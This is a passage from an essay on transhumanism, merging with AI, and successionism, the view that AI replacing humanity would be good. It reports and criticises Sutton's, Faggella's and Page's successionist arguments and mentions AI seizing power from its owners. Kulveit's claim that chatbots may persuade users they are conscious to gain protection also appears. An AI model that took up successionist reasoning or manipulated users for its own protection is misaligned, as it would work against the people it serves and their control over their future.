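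Transhumanists disagree about how serious the danger is. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, thinks that many people hear "AI is the next step in evolution" as "AI will exterminate us", and that this is bad biology. Bacteria did not die out when complex cells appeared, and birds flourished alongside mammals. These examples show that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones, but they are weak evidence that a superintelligence would leave people alone. The old forms that survived mostly had ways of living that the new ones did not take over, whereas people and machines would both need land and energy.

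Transhumanism doesn't depend on superintelligence. Bostrom points out that genetic tests, drugs for memory and mood, and closer links between people and computers would be enough to change human life profoundly, and that many transhumanists expect no sudden leap in AI. Someone can consistently want everyone to live to 200 while opposing the creation of a superintelligence.

### Would the enhanced person still be you?

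Huxley wanted "man remaining man", but a radical enough enhancement might end the person it was supposed to improve. The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes this objection to uploading in *Humanity's End* (2010), with an argument modeled on Pascal's wager. John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. If he is right, people who upload themselves die and leave behind a machine that merely acts like them. If he is wrong, they gain a better life, but by the time uploading is possible they could probably live long, healthy lives in their own bodies anyway. Agar concludes that uploading is a bad bet even for people who think Searle is probably wrong. The argument is weaker for someone who is about to die and has no other treatment.

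Agar has a different worry about people who keep their brains. If their powers became vastly greater, they might care little for their former relationships and projects, much as few adults care who won the games they played at four. He accepts moderate enhancement and objects only to radical enhancement.

The philosopher Susan Schneider examines the theory of identity that many transhumanists rely on, which holds that a person is a pattern of information that could survive a move from neurons to chips. In *Artificial You* (2019), she considers a scan that creates an upload but leaves the original brain unharmed. The person who gets up from the scanner and the upload both have the pattern, but they are two individuals who can disagree with each other, so having the pattern can't be enough to be that person. If it isn't enough in this case, it is hard to see why destroying the brain during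 the scan would make it enough. Enhancement raises a further problem because it is meant to change the pattern, and the theory doesn't specify how much can change before the person is gone.

Transhumanists usually reply that the change could be gradual. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time, checking after each layer that the patient notices no difference. The philosopher David Chalmers considers replacing 1 percent of a brain each month. It seems implausible that someone would die in any particular month, so he argues that the person probably survives all hundred. Bostrom suggests that enhanced people are more likely to remain themselves if they choose each step freely, keep their memories and many of their relationships, and gain new abilities without losing old ones. Few people think that growing up kills a child, even though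 it changes the child enormously.

The comparison with growing up is persuasive for slow enhancement of a living brain, but less so for replacing the brain, because many steps that each look harmless can add up to a loss. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, yet eventually there is no heap. The patient's reports wouldn't show whether such a loss had occurred, since a machine that copied the brain's behavior exactly would report that everything was fine whether or not it was conscious.

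The reply also makes enhancement slow. Someone who wants time to get used to each new ability, and the option to stop if it goes wrong, can't keep pace with AI developers who replace their models several times a year. Developers don't need to go slowly in this way, because nobody has to survive the change from one model to the next.

Embryo selection avoids the objection because it doesn't change anyone. If parents choose embryo 7 over embryo 3, the child from embryo 7 has the same genes it would have had without the test, and the child from embryo 3 is never born. Selection gives the parents a cleverer child than they would otherwise expect, without making any individual cleverer.

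### The same lineage with different traits

Enhancement can be hereditary without being a major evolutionary transition. Suppose a woman whose parents selected her embryo has a genetic advantage of 7 points. If she has children with an unselected partner, they inherit on average half of it, 3.5 points, and their children half of that. The advantage passes through eggs and sperm, as other inherited traits do. She is still one organism who grew from one cell, she reproduces as an individual, and she can have children with unselected people.

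The change could still be fast by evolutionary standards. If all parents in a population selected the best of ten embryos, a gain of 7 points would be almost half a standard deviation per generation, about three times the one-generation rate that Gingerich's combined fossil series gives for brain volume. But the finches on Daphne Major also evolved quickly while remaining finches. Even if enhanced people could eventually no longer have children with everyone else, the result would be a new species, which evolution has produced millions of times, and not a new level of organization.

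Enhancement does alter one part of the evolutionary process, the source of hereditary variation. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) describes editing embryos' genes as tightening the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution. A scientist could read about a useful variant in a database and write it into an embryo, whose descendants would inherit it. But the information still ends up in DNA, and the cell reads it as before, so gene editing is a weaker candidate for a new system of inheritance than copying trained AI models.

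Brain implants are not hereditary. The child of someone with a memory implant is born with an ordinary memory and will get an implant only if somebody pays for one. People and their implants could form a line of descent only under a rule like Rainey's for inherited AI assistants.

Uploading is the one form of enhancement that could go further. Uploads could reproduce without eggs, sperm or childhood, and a copy would inherit everything the original had learned. If the copies diverged, and some multiplied faster because of their differences, they would be a new Darwinian population that began with a human being. Unlike the complex cell, though, they would not have formed from separate organisms joining together.

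## Enhancement, merger and replacement

Writers use the phrase "the next stage of evolution" for three different futures. In one, people improve their own bodies and brains or choose their children's genes. In another, people combine with AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, for example, predicts an accelerated "fusion of man and machine" and suggests it could be the next stage of human evolution. In the third, AI takes humanity's place. Successionism is the view that this would be acceptable or good.

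| | Enhancement | Merger | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | People's bodies, brains or genes | How people think, because AI does part of their thinking | Who does the thinking and makes the decisions |
| Do existing people continue? | Yes, though embryo selection affects only future children | Yes with an implant; philosophers disagree about uploading | Perhaps alongside AI, perhaps not at all |
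| Who chooses? | Adults for themselves, parents for their children | Users, within limits set by AI companies | Mostly AI developers and their investors |
| What do descendants inherit? | Genes, but not implants | Nothing at birth, though anyone with the files can copy software | Trained models, code and much of human culture |
| How long does it take? | About 25 years per generation for genes | Months per person once implants work; unknown for uploading | Months per new model; unknown for superintelligence |

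Some cases fit more than one column. A person with a memory implant could count as enhanced or as merged, depending on how much of the thinking the implant does. An uploaded person could count as either, or as replaced if the upload turned out to have no mind.

### Altman and Musk on merging

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that people and machines were already merging. He argued that phones determine what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think, and that people in turn improve the algorithms that influence them. He thought the merger could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

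Altman wanted a merger because he expected two species to clash if both wanted to be dominant, since only one could be. He thought it would be better for everyone to be on the same team, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described was for humanity to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

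But Altman's examples don't show people and machines joining the same team. In a footnote, he wrote that "attention hacking" had left him angrier, unhappier and less able to concentrate, and that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made an effort to resist. The algorithms worked against his interests while he was supposedly merging with them. The partners in the complex cell came to share an interest because they reproduced together, and nothing comparable links a phone's owner to a social media feed.

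Elon Musk had a more specific plan. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay based partly on interviews with him, he describes AI as a third layer of the brain. The first is the limbic system, which produces feelings such as hunger and fear, and the second is the cortex, which does most of the thinking. An implant would connect both to a personal AI. If the AI solved a problem, its user would feel "I got it", just as people say "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry".

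Musk thinks the main obstacle to merging with AI is bandwidth, especially from people to machines, because typing with two thumbs is so slow. He argues that an AI would not wait for such a slow partner and would act independently, and that the more separate AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. People who don't merge could end up "like a house cat or something", which he considers a good outcome. He chose implants over genetics because children take twenty years to grow up.

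Musk also wants to prevent a few people from controlling AI. He says one Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster, but there would be less to fear if everyone had Superman's powers. He imagines billions of people, each with their own AI, making decisions about the future together. As a precedent for what might happen otherwise, he points out in Axios' *Elon Musk* that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small habitats, and few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees are left.

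Investors take the idea seriously. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announces an investment in a company that develops brain–computer interfaces and that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the funding round at a reported $252 million. OpenAI describes Merge Labs as a research lab with a long-term mission, so a product may be a long way off. In 2017, Musk told Wait But Why that he expected people without disabilities to be able to use an implant in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. Ramez Naam told the same site it might take fifty. As of September 2025, Neuralink's patients all had severe paralysis.

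### Could merged people keep up?

Musk's plan depended on people being able to merge with digital superintelligence before it developed too far. Altman argued in the same year that the merge would come sooner than most people thought, because computer hardware was improving exponentially and the number of smart people working on AI was growing exponentially too. But faster machines also make it harder for the human half of a merger to matter, because brains don't improve nearly as quickly.

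Suppose a person and an implanted AI contribute equally to their joint thinking at first, and the AI's contribution then doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. The brain's share falls from a half to a third after one year, a ninth after three, 3 percent after five and 0.1 percent after ten. Using the implant to make the brain ten times as capable as well would delay the decline by only about three years and four months. A different growth rate would change the timing, but the brain's share shrinks as long as AI keeps improving and the brain doesn't.

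Better bandwidth would do little to change this. According to Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, Musk estimated in 2024 that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. Zheng and Meister estimate that people think at about ten bits per second, so even a perfect connection could give people only a large, one-time increase in output, to about that rate.

The human in a merged pair can also slow it down. If a job needs 50 minutes of work from an AI and 10 minutes of judgment from a person, making the AI 100 times as fast cuts the total from an hour to ten and a half minutes. An AI working without the person's judgment would finish in 30 seconds, which is 21 times as fast. Wherever customers care more about speed than about that judgment, merged people would lose business unless they left more and more of the work to their machines. Pairs that did so would become hard to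 distinguish from AI that had replaced people.

Tim Urban, who wrote the Wait But Why essay, raised the difference in speed with Musk. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

His comparison with the layers of the brain suggests a better answer, that people might not need to keep up. The cortex can do far more than the limbic system, yet it spends much of its time getting the food and comfort that the limbic system drives people to seek. A powerful AI might similarly serve a slow human. But the cortex and the limbic system belong to one body and die together, while an AI on a company's servers can outlive its user. Developers would have to find some other way to make it serve that person reliably. A method that worked could also make AI serve people without implants, and without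 such a method, an implant would give an unreliable AI direct access to someone's brain. Urban himself warns that a hacker could change people's thoughts or votes through an implant without their noticing. Merging therefore depends on making AI safe and can't replace that work.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these plans, also objects on political grounds. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) asks who would own the computers that ran merged or uploaded minds, and who would get to merge. Torres expects the rich to merge and leave everyone else behind. Nobody can know this, but ownership is a serious problem for Musk's plan to spread power. If billions of people relied on a few companies for a third of their brain, those companies would have enormous power over them.

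Torres also notes an apparent change in Altman's position. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". That is closer to enhancement than to the merger he described in 2017. Torres doesn't believe the assurance and thinks AI companies' own forecasts imply replacement.

### The case for a successor

Some writers hope that machines will replace humans. Moravec called future machines our "mind children" because they would inherit human culture without human genes. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy if their children surpass them, and he thought people could take pride in machines that surpassed them too.

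Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by trial and error, thinks that some kind of succession is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
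3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people augmented with AI, so his argument covers merger as well as replacement. He accepts that the outcome could be good or bad.

The first and last steps are the most doubtful. Countries can agree on a single rule without agreeing on how to run the world. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Agreeing to limit AI would be much harder, because AI is far more valuable than those chemicals and has no obvious substitute, but that doesn't make it impossible. Humanity's power over other primates supports the last step, but the most intelligent people often work for less intelligent company owners.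 Such an arrangement might break down if AI became vastly more intelligent than its owners, which is a good reason to worry but not proof that succession is inevitable.

Sutton also thinks people should be proud of what they are creating. He asks Patel to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets produced life, and life is now producing designed minds. He calls the last step "a major transition" from replicators to designed things. People can have children without understanding how a mind works, whereas the makers of a designed mind understand it and can change it as they like.

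After the major transitions on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, life still copied itself, though in new ways. Sutton expects that future AI systems may not replicate at all, because each will design the next. That would depart from evolution by natural selection rather than continue it, so it wouldn't be a major transition in the biologists' sense. Today's AI doesn't fit Sutton's description well, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text and only partly understand the result. In this respect, a language model is more like a child than a designed machine.

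Patel accepts all four steps but doesn't share Sutton's optimism. He points out that even if people regard AI as their offspring, kinship doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The Nazis were human, and anyone who knew that the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. He would rather give AI good values before handing over power, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubts that there are values everyone shares and warns people against feeling entitled to control the future because they were here first, but he agrees that any change should be voluntary.

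Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants to choose humanity's successor carefully and does not think power alone would qualify an AI. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his interview series "Worthy Successor", he describes the series as a search for intelligences "that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His conversation with the journalist Robert Wright (2026) covers the traits a worthy successor would need and the kinds of succession to avoid.

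In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with members of think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He argued that the flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that AI might carry it much further and have better experiences than people can imagine. He suggested that, if so, people should let it.

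The audience wanted different futures. Some were transhumanists who hoped that a version of humanity would survive. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and theirs, though he expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company would accept nobody surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

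Faggella's argument depends on whether AI would be conscious, which nobody knows how to test reliably. If people handed the world over to an AI that only behaved as if it had experiences, the flame in his metaphor would go out, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. The metaphor also allows for people to remain alongside AI, since one torch can light another and keep burning. Conscious AI might be a wonderful addition to the universe, but that would be no reason for people to disappear.

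### Preferring one's own kind

Faggella and Sutton judge humanity from the point of view of the universe. Vox replies that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. On this view, people may want their own kind to survive without proving that it is the best possible kind, just as a mother may protect her daughter without showing that she is the most gifted child in the world.

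Vox recounts that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds. The word implies that favoring one's own species is a prejudice like racism. Ignoring the suffering of an AI that could feel would be a prejudice, but people can care about such an AI and still refuse to die for it. Most people put their own families first without believing that this entitles them to harm other families.

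An AI might prefer its own kind too, so this reply doesn't settle who should prevail in a conflict. It also doesn't require humanity to stay as it is. Vox points out that people have always changed themselves, and that farming even altered the shape of human jaws, so it considers defending a fixed human nature too weak a guide to the future. Someone could welcome large changes that people chose for themselves and their children and still object to others choosing humanity's extinction.

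Consent is a problem for successionists even by their own standards. If change must be voluntary, as Sutton says, a few researchers and investors can't choose it for eight billion people. Faggella might persuade an audience in New York, but its members could consent only for themselves.

### Why the idea might spread anyway

In October 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit offered an explanation of successionism that borrows from evolutionary theory. He treats ideas as competing for space in people's minds, and asks which ideas would do well among people who build AI, whether or not they are true.

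Many of those people know the arguments that powerful AI could be catastrophic, yet they work to make it more powerful. This is uncomfortable because nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Kulveit describes other sources of discomfort, including sadness at the expectation that machines will make human talents obsolete and dread at the thought of extinction. People also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technological progress is usually good.

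Successionism relieves all this discomfort by treating AI as humanity's rightful heir, which makes its builders heroes, obsolescence a kind of parenthood, and extinction progress. Kulveit expects the idea to draw on older ones, such as contempt for human failings and the belief that history has a direction. Chatbots may also help spread it, since a chatbot that persuades users it is conscious can gain attention and protection.

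Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but his account of its appeal doesn't show that it is false, because a comforting idea can still be true. One could explain the fear of AI in a similar way, for example by the thrill of knowing a terrible secret. But if AI developers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was right, as his account suggests, then the fact that some of them believe it is only weak evidence for it.

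### Transhumanism and antihumanism

Critics often treat transhumanists and successionists as a single movement. The poet and critic Adam Kirsch, in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), also pairs transhumanists with radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without people. In his view, both groups look forward to a world without us. Ćirković rejects this comparison in a review that covers both Kirsch's book and one by the science journalist Adam Becker.

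Ćirković's main reply is that "a world without us" can mean two things. If people died out in a catastrophe, their projects and values would end with them, but descendants who gradually became posthuman could keep those values and add others. Most living transhumanists, he writes, don't regard human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. People who enhance themselves can also still change their minds, whereas extinction rules out every later choice. He pictures the three positions as the corners of a triangle, with ordinary humanism and transhumanism close together and antihumanism far from both.

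He is right about most of the transhumanist tradition, which began with hopes for longer and better human lives. But he defines transhumanism very broadly, as any view that people can rationally improve the human condition. That definition would include a doctor who has never heard of uploading, which partly explains why he finds so little distance between humanism and transhumanism. The triangle also has no obvious place for the researcher at Faggella's symposium who was willing for nobody to survive. Kirsch's criticism applies well to that researcher, but not to someone who wants everyone to live to 200.

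Ćirković also quotes an article in which Hanson argues that AI systems are "literally our descendants" and that natural selection favors instincts to help even strange descendants. But an AI model shares no genes with its makers, so their relatedness is zero. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would therefore never favor helping it in ways that harm one's own children, however much the AI benefits. Hanson could answer that AI inherits human culture, as Moravec thought, but he would then need a different argument, because people's instincts towards their children evolved because they spread genes.

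### From "next stage" to "inevitable" and "good"

Sutton's *The future of AI*, the abstract of a lecture he gave in February 2026, suggests viewing AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". In that case, he writes, people should embrace it with courage and pride. According to Torres, Page reportedly went further, calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and saying the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Sutton and Page both infer what people should want from where they think evolution is going.

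Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian Huxley's grandfather and Darwin's most famous defender, argued against this kind of reasoning in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Some of his contemporaries thought that the struggle for existence had produced everything admirable in nature, and that society should therefore imitate it. Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said. Explaining how good and evil tendencies arose doesn't give us a reason to prefer either.

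T. H. Huxley thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled people, because "fittest" sounds like "best" but in nature means only best suited to present conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might eventually be lichens and microscopic algae. They would have survived without being better than the oaks and roses they replaced. A superintelligence might likewise beat people in every competition for money, energy and influence. That would show only that it was better suited to such competitions.

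In an introduction he added in 1894, Huxley compared civilization to a garden. Left alone, a garden fills with weeds, which grow better than roses in the local soil and weather. People prefer the roses, so the gardener has to keep weeding. Huxley thought moral progress similarly depended on resisting the struggle for existence.

The claim that AI will inevitably replace people is a separate one, and natural selection gives it little support because evolution has no fixed direction. The argument therefore has to rest on economics and politics, as Sutton's four steps mostly do, and people can change laws and investments. Predicting that replacement is inevitable could even help bring it about, if people who believed the prediction stopped trying to prevent it. Replacement could also be inevitable without being good, just as aging is inevitable but doctors still treat the diseases of old age.

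A new stage of evolution doesn't usually require the end of the previous one. Ćirković gives several examples besides bacteria and birds. Microbes that live without oxygen survived the arrival of microbes that use it, and species that reproduce without sex still exist alongside sexual ones. Simple cells even gained new places to live when complex cells appeared, and many now live inside animals.

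But survival can mean very little, as it does for the gorillas Musk mentions, which live in small numbers in places that people have left to them. The species most like *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and all other human species, are extinct, though scientists still debate how much our own species had to do with it.

Huxley's argument also applies to opponents of replacement. If we can't appeal to nature to show that a superintelligence should take over, we can't use it to show that human beings should stay in charge or stay as they are either. People can still want humanity to continue without justifying that preference by appealing to nature.
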